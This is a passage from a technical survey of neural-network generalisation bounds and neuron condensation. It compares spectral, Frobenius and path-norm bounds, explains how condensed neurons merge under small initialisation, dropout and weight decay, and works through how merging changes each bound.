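Width and depth hardly appear in the formula, but they can affect the bound through the norms. When the reference matrices are zero, the ratio of the $(2,1)$ norm to the spectral norm ranges from 1, when a single neuron has all the weight, to $m$, for the identity matrix. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes the bound with an explicit factor of $D\sqrt m$ times a correction. Golowich and colleagues observe that the sum in $C$ has $D$ terms that are each at least 1, so $C$ is at least $D^{3/2}$ times the product of spectral norms. With 10,000 examples, and with $R$, $\gamma$ and the product all equal to 1, the complexity term reaches order 1 at 22 layers.

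Whether the spectral or the Frobenius bound is better depends on the weight matrices. Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 neurons and its reference matrices are zero. If every weight matrix is the identity, the Frobenius bound has a norm factor of $10^{10}$, which the depth factor raises to about $5\times10^{10}$, while the spectral bound's $C$ is about 3,200. If every weight matrix has a single non-zero entry of 1, the product of the norm and depth factors in the Frobenius bound is only 4.7, while $C$ is 32.

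### What spectral norms alone cannot control

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that the product of spectral norms in $C$ is necessary. The class of ReLU networks whose product is at most $\pi$ has complexity at least of order $\pi\,\|X\|_F/n$, because it contains linear functions. Their lower bound does not include the sum in $C$, so it leaves open how much of the sum is necessary.

Golowich and colleagues show that a bound needs more than the product of spectral norms, because the complexity can be larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$ when only the spectral norms are limited. This happens, for example, in a single linear layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs. Take $n = m^2$ examples, one for each entry of the matrix, where the input has a single coordinate equal to 1 and the loss depends on a single output. To fit random signs, the matrix should have entries with those signs. A matrix of random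 signs has a Frobenius norm of $m$ but a spectral norm of only about $2\sqrt m$. If it is scaled to Frobenius norm 1, it fits every sign at level $1/m = 1/\sqrt n$, whereas scaling it to spectral norm 1 gives a level of about $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt m/2$.

This example has many outputs, and for deeper networks the construction of Golowich and colleagues uses an activation function that doesn't act on each neuron separately. That left some doubt about ordinary networks with one output. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) resolved this for one hidden layer by showing that limiting the hidden layer's Frobenius norm gives a bound independent of width, but limiting its spectral norm in general does not. The spectral norm is enough, however, for sufficiently smooth activation functions and for certain convolutional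 networks, which apply the same weights to many patches of the input.

For the Frobenius norm, the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues is of order $MR/\sqrt n$, with no factor for width or depth. Any bound for that class must therefore include the product of norms and the rate $1/\sqrt n$, and only the factor $\sqrt D$ might be removable. Any further improvement would have to use a property of trained networks that these norms do not measure.

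### The bounds side by side

The table omits constants, confidence terms and logarithms of $n$. The first row is for the 0–1 loss. The other rows are for a loss with slope at most 1, and the margin loss adds a factor of $1/\gamma$ to these bounds. Inputs have length at most $R$ unless the last column gives another limit. $M$ is the product over layers of the relevant norm, and the reference matrices are zero.

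| Bound | Gap at most of order | Explicit width | Explicit depth | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues) | $\sqrt{pD\log p\,/\,n}$ | through $p$; about $\sqrt{md/n}$ for two layers | $\sqrt D$, and through $p$ | ReLU or other piecewise linear neurons; fixed architecture; weights of any size |
| Path norm | $R\sum_j \lvert a_j\rvert\,\lVert w_j\rVert\,/\sqrt n$ | none | two layers only | ReLU; one output |
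| Peeling (Neyshabur and colleagues) | $2^D R\prod_j \lVert W_j\rVert_F\,/\sqrt n$ | none | $2^D$ | ReLU; one output |
| Peeling inside a logarithm (Golowich and colleagues) | $\sqrt D\,R\prod_j \lVert W_j\rVert_F\,/\sqrt n$ | none | $\sqrt D$ | ReLU or other homogeneous neurons |
| The same, with sums of absolute weights | $M R_\infty\sqrt{(D+\log d)/n}$ | none | $\sqrt D$ | input coordinates at most $R_\infty$; slope at most 1; zero output at zero |
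| Size-independent (Golowich and colleagues) | $MR\sqrt{\log(M/\Gamma)}\,/\,n^{1/4}$ | none | none | Frobenius product at most $M$; spectral product at least $\Gamma$; homogeneous neurons |
| Spectral margin (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky) | $RC\log m\,/\sqrt n$ | $\log m$; up to $m$ more through $C$ | none written; at least $D^{3/2}$ through $C$ | slope at most 1; zero output at zero; reference matrices fixed in advance |

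## What is condensation, and how is a network's effective width measured?

The norms in these bounds measure how large a network's weights are, but not how many different functions its hidden neurons compute. The number of different functions can be far smaller than the width when the neurons condense into a few groups. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or weaken, rather than a state that every network reaches. The effective width $k$ is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can reproduce the trained network's function, exactly or within a stated tolerance.

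### How aligned neurons merge

Suppose the input weight vectors of a group $G$ of ReLU neurons all point in the same direction, so that $w_j = \ell_j u$ with lengths $\ell_j > 0$ and a shared unit vector $u$. Because ReLU is homogeneous, one can pull each length out of its neuron:

$$\sum_{j\in G} a_j\,[w_j\cdot x]_+ = \Big(\sum_{j\in G} a_j\ell_j\Big)\,[u\cdot x]_+ .$$

A single neuron with input weights $u$ and the output weight in brackets computes the same function as the group. Replacing each group with such a neuron gives the merged network.

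A neuron's direction includes its bias. The neurons $[x-1]_+$ and $[2x-1]_+$ start to rise at $x=1$ and $x=1/2$, and no single neuron equals their sum. With the bias as a second coordinate, their input vectors are $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which point in different directions. The neuron $[2x-2]_+$ can be merged with $[x-1]_+$ because its input vector, $(2,-2)$, points in the same direction as $(1,-1)$.

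For tanh neurons the identity is only approximate, because tanh flattens out, so the length of the weight vector affects the shape of the output. Doubling the weights nearly doubles the output when the weighted sum is small ($\tanh 0.2 = 0.197$, and $2\tanh 0.1 = 0.199$), but not when it is large ($\tanh 2 = 0.96$, and $2\tanh 1 = 1.52$). Two tanh neurons merge exactly if their input weight vectors are equal in length as well as direction, or if one is the negative of the other.

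### From few groups to more

In one example from the overview, a network with 100 hidden ReLU neurons learns a sum of four ReLUs of a single input, with kinks at $-0.3$, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so four neurons would be enough. The initial weights are tiny, with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$. Early in training, the active neurons gather around a few directions, and the number of directions grows as training continues. Some neurons never change direction because they output zero on every training input and so have zero gradient. The network starts with a function that a very narrow network could compute, and becomes more complex as needed to fit the data.

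The merging identity also works in reverse. Splitting a neuron into two copies with the same input weights, and dividing its output weight between them, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the original network is at a critical point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, the wider network is too. The gradient for each copy's output weight equals the original neuron's, and the gradient for its input weights is the original neuron's times the copy's share of the output weight, so all the gradients are still zero. The loss landscape of a wide network therefore contains every critical point of every narrower network, a result known as the embedding principle.

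Splitting never reduces the number of independent directions in which the loss curves downward, and may increase it. A local minimum of the narrow network can therefore become a saddle point of the wide one, and training can leave it by moving the copies apart. In 50 training runs per width, Xu and colleagues found that the loss plateaued at similar values across widths, but that wider networks were more likely to stay at low losses. This is one reason to train a wide network even if it ends up equivalent to a narrow one.

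### Small initial weights

With small initial weights, neurons align before the network's output has grown noticeably. For squared loss and very small training steps, the input weights of neuron $j$ change, up to a constant factor, according to

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = a_j D(w_j), \qquad D(w) = \frac1n \sum_{i:\, w\cdot x_i > 0} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,x_i .$$

While the weights are tiny, $f(x_i)$ is close to zero, and $D(w)$ depends only on which training inputs switch the neuron on. Neurons with the same on–off pattern therefore have the same vector $D(w)$, and they turn towards it if $a_j$ is positive and away from it if $a_j$ is negative. Turning takes a fixed amount of time, while growing from an initial scale $s$ to a useful size takes a time of order $\log(1/s)$, so the turning finishes first if $s$ is small enough.

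*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) made this argument precise for two-layer ReLU networks. By a time of order $\log(1/s)$, every neuron has either aligned with one of a few directions determined by the data or become inactive on all training inputs. The theorem excludes a small fraction of neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, and assumes a condition on the data that always holds for two-dimensional inputs. Each on–off pattern has at most one such direction, and there are usually far fewer directions than patterns. Earlier analyses of particular data sets found one or two directions, and in one case four. How small $s$ must be depends on the data but not on the width.

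How initial weights should scale with width is the subject of a phase diagram by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. They write the network as $\frac1\alpha\sum_j a_j[w_j\cdot x]_+$, with initial standard deviations $\beta_1$ for the output weights and $\beta_2$ for the input weights. Two exponents, unrelated to the margin $\gamma$ of the earlier bounds, describe how these scales change as the width $m$ grows:

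$$\frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{\alpha} \approx m^{-\gamma}, \qquad \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} \approx m^{-\gamma'} .$$

The theorems concern the relative change of the input weights, which is the largest distance they move from their starting point during training, divided by their initial norm. As $m$ goes to infinity, and with high probability:

- If $\gamma < 1$ or $\gamma' > \gamma - 1$, the relative change goes to zero. This is the linear regime, where the hidden neurons barely turn and the network trains much like a linear model with fixed features.
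- If $\gamma > 1$ and $\gamma' < \gamma - 1$, the relative change goes to infinity, provided that training reaches a small loss. This is the condensed regime.

The boundary depends on whether the input weights must grow for the network to fit the labels. At the start, $m$ neurons together can produce outputs of order $m\cdot m^{-\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, this is enough to fit labels of ordinary size with only small changes to the weights. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the weights must grow. Growth in the output weights alone is enough if they start out much smaller than the input weights, which is the case $\gamma' > \gamma - 1$. Otherwise the input weights must grow too.

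LeCun and He initialisations have $\gamma = \gamma' = 1/2$ and lie in the linear regime. Xavier initialisation has $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma' = 0$ and lies on the boundary. Very wide two-layer networks with standard settings should therefore not condense through this mechanism alone. If all weights start with standard deviation $m^{-c}$ and $\alpha = 1$, then $\gamma = 2c$ and $\gamma' = 0$, so the condensed regime begins at $c = 1/2$. The width-100 example above has $c = 2$, which places it in the condensed regime.

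The evidence that neurons form groups is experimental, since neither theorem proves it. Luo and colleagues trained networks with $10^3$, $10^4$ and $10^6$ neurons on four one-dimensional points. As the width increased, the groups became tighter in the condensed regime but stayed about equally tight on the boundary. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, also formed groups in the condensed regime.

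*Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to a wide class of smooth activation functions. The activation function affects how many groups the neurons form early in training. In the overview's experiments, tanh neurons gathered around one pair of opposite directions, and neurons with the activation $x\tanh x$ gathered around two pairs.

### When early alignment prevents a good fit

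Condensation can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion describe a family of three-point data sets on which a network of any width, started from small enough weights, never reaches zero training loss. One such data set has inputs $-0.95$, 0 and 0.95 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons can fit it exactly, for example as $[x+0.05]_+ + [-x+0.05]_+$.

On this data set, all active neurons with positive output weights first align with a single direction, in which the input weight is zero and only the bias matters. They are then on at all three points and act as one linear neuron. As they grow, their combined output approaches the least-squares line, which is the constant 0.7, leaving errors of 0.3 at the outer points and 0.6 at the middle point. A neuron with a positive output weight that is on at only one of the outer points would reduce the loss, but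 none remains after alignment. A neuron with a negative output weight would increase the loss, whatever its direction. The network therefore stays at an effective width of one, although it needs a width of two.

Earlier theorems had shown that infinitely wide networks reach the global minimum, but they assume smooth activation functions or infinite data.

### Dropout

Dropout switches neurons off at random during training. Each neuron's output is zero with probability $1-q$, and otherwise the network multiplies it by $1/q$ to keep the average unchanged. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, show that this favours condensation. Let $o_j(x_i) = a_j[w_j\cdot x_i]_+$ be the contribution of neuron $j$ to the output. For dropout on the last hidden layer and a squared loss with a factor of 1/2, averaging over the random switches gives

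$$\text{average dropout loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \frac{1-q}{2qn}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m o_j(x_i)^2 .$$

The extra term is the variance that the switches add to the output. Once the network fits the data, the neurons' contributions must add up to a fixed value at each training point, and the extra term is smallest when they are as equal as possible. Two neurons that jointly fit the output of a single ReLU should therefore each produce half of it. In any other split, their deviations from half cancel in the sum but still increase the extra term.

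Zhang and Xu prove a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs and an added linear term. If the network fits the data exactly, and two neurons facing the same way have different kinks within the same inner gap between neighbouring training inputs, then an arbitrarily small change to the weights lowers the penalty while keeping the fit. The number of training points therefore limits how many kinks the network can have in these gaps at a minimum of the penalty, whatever its width.

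In their experiments, tanh networks with 1,000 neurons started in the linear regime. The weights condensed with dropout and stayed near their initial values without it. An ordinary network that had already fitted the data also condensed after dropout was turned on. Training on random batches of two examples produced no clear groups, so noise alone was not enough. Dropout does not always condense a network either, because with a single training point, neurons can make equal contributions while pointing in many different directions.

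### Weight decay

Weight decay can also condense a network that starts in the linear regime. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows this process in a network with one input and 200 hidden ReLU neurons. The target is $0.2\,[x-\tfrac13]_+ + 0.2\,[-x-\tfrac13]_+$, and the training inputs are $-1$, $-1/3$, $1/3$ and $1$. The initial weights have a standard deviation of $200^{-0.4}$, or about 0.12. The network is trained for 80,000 full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of $\lambda = 0.001$.

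The study tracks each neuron's amplitude $A_j = |a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ and the angle $\theta_j$ of its input vector, with the bias included. The sum of the amplitudes is the path norm. Let $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on training point $i$, and define

$$Q(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\,[x_i\cos\theta + \sin\theta]_+ , \qquad \frac{d\theta_j}{dt} = -\frac{2a_j}{\|w_j\|}\,Q'(\theta_j).$$

Neurons with positive output weights turn towards minima of $Q$, and those with negative output weights towards maxima. Between the angles at which a training point switches on or off, $Q$ is a single sine wave, so it generally has at most $4n$ maxima and minima in total. The number of possible group directions at any moment therefore depends on the number of training points, not the width. Weight decay does not appear in the equation for the angles, so it affects them only by changing the errors and the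 lengths.

Training goes through three stages. In the first, the network fits the data quickly, and the training loss reaches its minimum at step 447. The directions are still widely scattered. The errors do not vanish completely, because weight decay keeps pulling the output towards zero. They settle near

$$e \approx -\lambda\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1} y ,$$

where the matrix $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how much a training step on one example changes the predictions on the others.

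The second stage lasts until about step 16,000. Weight decay shrinks the amplitudes, and $K$ shrinks with them. By the formula above, the errors then grow and the minima of $Q$ deepen. The neurons turn more strongly towards these minima, but their directions are still dispersed at the end of this stage.

In the third stage, the amplitudes barely change. For a neuron with a positive output weight that equals the length of its input vector, the amplitude follows

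$$\frac{dA_j}{dt} = -2A_j\big(\lambda + 2Q(\theta_j)\big),$$

so it stops shrinking when $Q(\theta_j)$ reaches $-\lambda/2$. The two main groups keep narrowing, at a roughly exponential rate. Xu and colleagues prove a contraction of this kind for neurons that are close enough to a slowly moving minimum, as long as their output weights and input lengths are equal and the same training points remain active. With a minimum of depth $\lambda/2$, their rate is close to $\lambda$ for a narrow group. That is a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps, or about 600 over the whole stage. By the end, every neuron that is active on the data belongs to a tight group. Besides the two main groups, there is a third with low amplitude, which adds almost a constant to the output.

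The test loss, measured at 10,000 evenly spaced points, falls long after the network has fitted the training data, and the learned function gradually approaches the target. The study does not separate the fall in the second stage from the fall in the third. Doing so would help distinguish two explanations, because a smaller path norm could explain an improvement in the second stage but hardly one in the third.

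With the same initial weights but no weight decay, the network fitted the data quickly and did not condense. With much smaller initial weights, of order $1/m$, it condensed without weight decay but took longer to fit the data. On three other targets with three kinks each, weight decay again produced narrow groups, but more than are necessary to represent the target. The effective width can therefore exceed the smallest width that can represent the target, even after complete condensation.

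### Evidence from larger networks

The overview includes a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with tanh activation, very small initial weights and a single convolutional layer of 32 filters. Each filter has nine weights, which it applies to every $3\times3$ patch of the image. When the network reached 100% training accuracy, each filter's weight vector pointed close to one of two opposite directions. Test accuracy was 97.62%.

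ResNet-18, which has 18 layers of weights, is a better test of ordinary practice. In a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Xu and colleagues found clear groups in the last convolutional layer but much weaker ones in the first. A single effective width for the whole network would not show this difference.

The evidence from Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, comes from small models trained on artificial tasks. In the weight-decay study, Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer to apply pairs of simple operations, such as adding 5 or subtracting 2, to a number in its input. Two pairs never appeared in training. They compared a run with a weight decay coefficient of 0.8 to a run without weight decay, using the same data and initial weights. With weight decay, the rows of the query and key matrices, which determine how the model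 relates one position to another, became aligned, and accuracy on the unseen pairs was substantially higher. But the norms of these matrices also shrank, so the experiment doesn't show which change improved accuracy. In similar experiments in the overview, with weight decay fixed at 0.01, condensation was stronger when the initial weights were smaller.

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, studied redundancy in larger image classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNet and Inception networks, at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They counted a neuron or filter as redundant if its outputs were approximately a linear combination of those of others in the same layer, a looser condition than alignment. In most of their networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant units. But the number of non-redundant units also increased, so effective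 width by this measure was not constant.

Networks that memorised random labels also developed redundant units, so a small effective width relative to the actual width does not guarantee good predictions. Dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on how redundancy grew with width, although they strongly affected alignment in the two-layer experiments. This difference may be partly due to the different measures used.

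### Measuring effective width with a threshold

Trained neurons are rarely exactly parallel, so any count of distinct directions needs a tolerance. The most direct method uses the cosine similarity of two neurons' input vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and $-1$ when they are opposite. Zhang and Xu count the fewest representative directions such that every neuron has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with at least one of them. By this measure, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, had a lower ratio of effective to actual neurons with dropout than without.

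The choice of 0.95 matters a great deal, as two artificial layers of 1,000 neurons with one input and a bias show. In the first layer, the directions are evenly spaced around the circle, so there is no condensation. In the second, they form four equal groups centred 90 degrees apart, each spread evenly over one degree. The last column gives an upper bound on how much the output can change when every neuron takes on the direction of its representative, as a multiple of the path norm times the largest input length. The bound holds because two unit vectors with cosine similarity $\tau$ are $\sqrt{2(1-\tau)}$ apart, and the ReLU cannot increase the resulting difference.

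| Cosine threshold | Evenly spaced directions | Four narrow groups | Largest possible output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 67 | 4 | 0.045 |
| 0.9999 | 200 | 4 | 0.014 |
| 0.99999 | 500 | 8 | 0.0045 |
| exactly 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the layer without any condensation has an effective width of 10, just 1% of its actual width, so a low count alone does not show condensation. The condensed layer's count, however, stays at four over a wide range of thresholds. The problem largely disappears in high dimensions, because random directions are nearly perpendicular and a threshold of 0.95 keeps them apart. A count is therefore easier to interpret when it is measured at several thresholds and compared with the count for the same layer before training.

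Merging neurons whose directions are only approximately equal can also change the network's function substantially. With a path norm of 5, inputs of length at most 1 and a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95, the output can change by up to 1.6. The actual change is usually smaller because errors from different neurons partly cancel. Comparing the outputs of the merged and original networks directly is safer than relying on the threshold.

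Weak neurons can also inflate a count that ignores amplitude. In the weight-decay study, neurons that were inactive on all the training data kept their scattered directions while their amplitudes vanished.

### Outputs and ranks

Comparing the neurons' outputs on data avoids some of these problems. Two neurons have nearly the same outputs if their weights differ only along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, even when their weight vectors are far from parallel. In the MNIST network, the groups were clearer in the filters' outputs than in their weights. But neurons with similar outputs on the data may differ on other inputs, so merging them may change the network's output on those inputs.

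Another measure is the rank of the matrix of neuron outputs, which has one row per example and one column per neuron. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns, and the network can reproduce the other neurons' contribution on these examples by adjusting the output weights of the independent ones. The rank can be smaller than the number of groups, since neurons in different groups may be linearly dependent. It also cannot exceed the number of examples, so on the four training points of the weight-decay study it is at most four even before training. Casper and colleagues use an approximate version, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

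A low stable rank of the weight matrix means that the weight vectors lie close to a low-dimensional space, but they may still form many groups. If the neurons form $k$ perpendicular groups with equal sums of squared lengths, the stable rank is $k$. But 1,000 unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle have a stable rank of 2, although no two point the same way.

### The exact minimum, and why near cases are hard

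The exact minimum number of hidden neurons needed to compute the same function is easy to find for tanh networks with one hidden layer. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that first removes neurons with zero input weights, adding their constant output to the output bias. It then merges neurons whose input weights and biases are equal or opposite, and removes any merged neuron whose output weight is zero. No network with fewer hidden neurons than the result computes the same function. With sorting, the algorithm takes time of order $m\log m$ for $m$ hidden neurons.

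For ReLU networks, merging parallel neurons does not always give the minimum number of neurons. Since $[-t]_+ = [t]_+ - t$, a pair of neurons with opposite directions equals one neuron plus a linear function. The linear functions from all such pairs add up to one linear function, which two neurons can compute. The 1,000 evenly spaced directions in the table form 500 opposite pairs, so 502 neurons are enough to reproduce the function exactly.

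Exact redundancy has probability zero under random weights, so the practical question is how close a network is to one with fewer neurons. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank as the smallest exact width reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most $\epsilon$. A simple method for estimating it goes through the neurons in order and adds each one to an existing group if it is within $\epsilon$ of that group's first member. This gives only an upper bound. For three neurons with equal biases and input weights 3, 4 and 5, and $\epsilon = 1$, the method starts a group at 3, adds 4 to it, and starts a second group for 5, although changing all three weights to 4 would leave only one group.

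Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, even for networks with a single input, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. With one input, each neuron's weight and bias define a point in the plane, and the task includes covering these points with as few squares as possible. The proof arranges the points so that a small enough cover exists exactly when a given logical formula has a solution.

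This is a worst-case result, and tightly condensed networks may be easy cases. Finding the best clusters of points is also hard in general, yet simple methods often work well when the clusters are clear. An upper bound on the proximate rank is still useful, because it proves that a narrower network exists nearby. However, a high proximate rank does not rule out a narrow network with similar outputs, since networks with very different weights can compute similar functions.

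## Which bounds become smaller when condensed neurons are merged?

Merging condensed neurons doesn't change the function a network computes, so its training loss and population risk stay the same. If a bound falls after merging, the original bound was loose. Papers on condensation often present it as a reason to expect good generalisation. *Understanding the Initial Condensation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with condensed weights tend to generalise better because a network's complexity bounds its generalisation error, but a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error.

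The argument would still be useful if merging neurons made a vacuous bound informative. Whether merging does this depends on how the bound measures complexity.

### A condensed network with 1,000 neurons

As an example, consider a two-layer ReLU network with $m = 1{,}000$ hidden neurons, $d = 20$ inputs and no biases, trained on $n = 10{,}000$ examples whose inputs have length at most 1. The neurons form $k = 4$ groups of 250. The input weight vectors in each group share one direction, and the four directions are perpendicular. Every input weight vector has length 0.1. The output weights are 0.1 in two of the groups and $-0.1$ in the other two, so that the network can predict both labels.

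Each group acts as a single neuron whose input length times absolute output weight is $250 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2.5$. Because ReLU is homogeneous, we can split this product between the two layers in any way. We split it equally in the merged network below, so each neuron has an input length and an absolute output weight of $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. The effective width is also four, because the function has kinks along four different planes and each kink needs its own neuron.

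| Quantity | 1,000 neurons | 4 merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\text{parameters}/n}$ | 1.45 | 0.092 |
| Path norm | 10 | 10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of input lengths × length of output weight vector | 316 | 20 |
| Norm factor $C$ of the spectral margin bound | 347 | 33 |

Three of the five quantities fall, two of them by exactly $\sqrt{m/k} = 15.8$, and the other two do not change.

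### Counting parameters

The original network has $1{,}000 \times 21 = 21{,}000$ weights and the merged one has 84, which gives the first row of the table. That row leaves out constants and logarithms, which make a large difference here. The bound derived earlier by counting labellings has a complexity term of $2\sqrt{md\log(en/d)/n}$ for the 0–1 loss. With four neurons this term is 0.48, compared with 0.092 in the table, and the confidence term raises the bound on the gap to 0.52. With 1,000 neurons the formula gives 7.6, but the derivation doesn't apply because it needs at least $md = 20{,}000$ examples.

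The explicit theorem of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues gives almost the same answer. For the merged network, it limits the number of labellings of the sample to

$$2\left(\frac{2en\cdot 4}{80}\right)^{80}\cdot\, 2\left(\frac{4en}{84}\right)^{84} \approx e^{1236},$$

and Massart's lemma turns this into a complexity term of $\sqrt{2 \times 1236/n} \approx 0.50$. For the original network the theorem would need at least 41,000 examples.

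Merging makes the bound barely non-vacuous. If the network fits its training data perfectly, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 52%, which is no better than guessing when the two labels are equally common. The improvement is clearer in the number of examples needed to bring the complexity term down to 0.1, which falls from about 134 million with 1,000 neurons to about 344,000 with four. These figures assume that someone fixed the width of four before seeing the data.

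### Merging never raises the path norm

Consider a group $G$ of neurons with a shared direction, input lengths $\ell_j > 0$ and output weights $a_j$. Before merging, the group contributes $\sum_{j\in G} |a_j|\,\ell_j$ to the path norm. The merged neuron contributes the absolute value of the sum, and by the triangle inequality

$$\Big|\sum_{j\in G} a_j\ell_j\Big| \le \sum_{j\in G} |a_j|\,\ell_j .$$

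The two sides are equal exactly when all the non-zero output weights in the group have the same sign. Summing the inequality over all groups shows that merging never raises the path norm, and lowers it only if some group contains output weights of opposite signs, regardless of how many neurons are in the group.

Suppose 150 neurons in each group of the example keep their sign and 100 take the opposite sign. The path norm of the original network is still 10, because it uses absolute values. After merging, each group contributes $(150 - 100) \times 0.01 = 0.5$, so the path norm is 2. The path-norm bound on the complexity falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

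This reduction comes from cancellation, and there is probably little cancellation in practice. Whether condensation comes from small initial weights or weight decay, neurons with positive output weights turn in different directions from those with negative ones, as described earlier, so they usually end up in different groups. Dropout and weight decay also penalise neurons that cancel each other.

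Without cancellation, weight decay does not favour the narrower, merged network over the condensed one. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) merges two active neurons by gradually moving one neuron's contribution into the other until the first neuron is zero. If the two have the same direction and the same output sign, neither the function nor the sum of squared weights changes during the merge. The regularised training loss is therefore the same for the condensed network, the merged network and every network in between.

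The path norm depends on the weights, so networks that compute the same function can have different path norms, as Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) point out in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*. In *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, E, Ma and Wu (2019) use the Barron norm, which depends only on the function. It is the smallest value that the path norm can take, or approach, over all representations of the function, including those with infinitely many neurons. (They measure input weights by the sum of absolute values instead of the length.) Their Rademacher bound for functions with Barron norm at most $Q$, on inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, is $2Q\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$, which does not depend on width. For a network with cancelling neurons, merging therefore gives a better estimate of the Barron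 norm, which was already small before the merge.

Reducing the number of neurons further can increase the path norm. Six neurons in three opposite pairs can compute $|x_1| + |x_2| + |x_3|$ with a path norm of 6. Since $|t| = 2[t]_+ - t$, the function also equals $2[x_1]_+ + 2[x_2]_+ + 2[x_3]_+$ minus a linear function, which two neurons can compute. This version uses only five neurons, but its path norm is $6 + 2\sqrt3 \approx 9.5$.

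### The product of Frobenius norms

In the example, both layers have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{10}$ before and after merging. In general, the product of the two norms is at least the path norm, and the two are equal when each neuron's absolute output weight is the same multiple of its input length. The merged neurons can always be rescaled to meet this condition. The merged network's Frobenius product then equals its path norm, which is at most the original path norm and so at most the original Frobenius product.

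The rescaling matters when groups have different sizes. Zhou and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues in their overview of condensation, merge each group by keeping the shared input weights and adding up the output weights. For one group of 100 neurons and another with a single neuron, all with input weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1, this rule raises the Frobenius product from 101 to 141 without changing the function. Rescaling the two merged neurons brings it back to 101.

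A small effective width does not tighten the Frobenius bound, for the same reason that it does not tighten the path-norm bound. With the constants of Golowich and colleagues, the Frobenius bound on the complexity is 0.27 both before and after merging, compared with 0.20 for the path-norm bound.

### The spectral margin bound

The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky becomes smaller because it contains the sum of the lengths of the neurons' input weight vectors, which is smaller for one strong neuron than for the copies it replaces. In the example, each group of 250 neurons of length 0.1 contributes 25 to the sum before merging and $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$ after. The length of the output weight vector stays at $\sqrt{10}$, so for the four groups together, the product of the sum and this length falls from $100\sqrt{10} \approx 316$ to $4\sqrt{2.5}\sqrt{10} = 20$.

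The complete norm factor $C$ takes a little more work. The hidden layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2.5}$ in both networks, and the output layer has $\sqrt{10}$, so their product is 5. The ratio of the sum of lengths to the spectral norm is 63.2 for the original hidden layer and 4 for the merged one. For the single output neuron it is 1. Hence

$$C = 5\,\big(63.2^{2/3} + 1\big)^{3/2} \approx 347 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = 5\,\big(4^{2/3} + 1\big)^{3/2} \approx 33 .$$

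The logarithm of the largest layer size also falls, from 6.9 to 3.0, because the largest layer of the merged network is its input. With a margin of $\gamma = 1$ and constants omitted, the complexity term is 24 for the original network and about 1 for the merged one. The usual conversion from covering numbers to Rademacher complexity introduces a constant of 12, so the bound is vacuous in both cases.

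Merging cannot bring $C$ below the path norm. For a two-layer network with one output and reference matrices of zero, $C$ is at least the sum of the input lengths times $\|a\|$. Since $\|a\|$ is at least as large as any single output weight,

$$\|a\|\sum_j \|w_j\| \;\ge\; \sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\| .$$

For a wide condensed network, the spectral bound thus starts far above the path-norm bound. Merging removes most of this excess but does not reduce the path-norm bound. An older bound in Lei and Xie's comparison of two-layer results behaves like the spectral bound. Its main term is $\sqrt m$ times the product of the hidden layer's Frobenius norm and the output layer's spectral norm. With reference weights of zero, merging also reduces that term from 316 to 20.

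Lei and Xie's own bound depends on how far the neurons have moved from their initial weights, but merged neurons have no initial weights. One could measure their distance from zero instead, but that gives up the advantage of measuring from the initial weights. This advantage is small if condensation came from tiny initial weights, because the distance moved is then nearly equal to the norm of the trained weights.

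### Sampling neurons instead of merging them

The path-norm bound depends little on width because a network with a small path norm is always close to some narrow network, whether or not its neurons condense. The proof uses a random sampling argument known as Maurey's lemma. *Approximation power of random neural networks* (2019) credits a 1980 paper by Gilles Pisier for the lemma and a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron for its use with neural networks.

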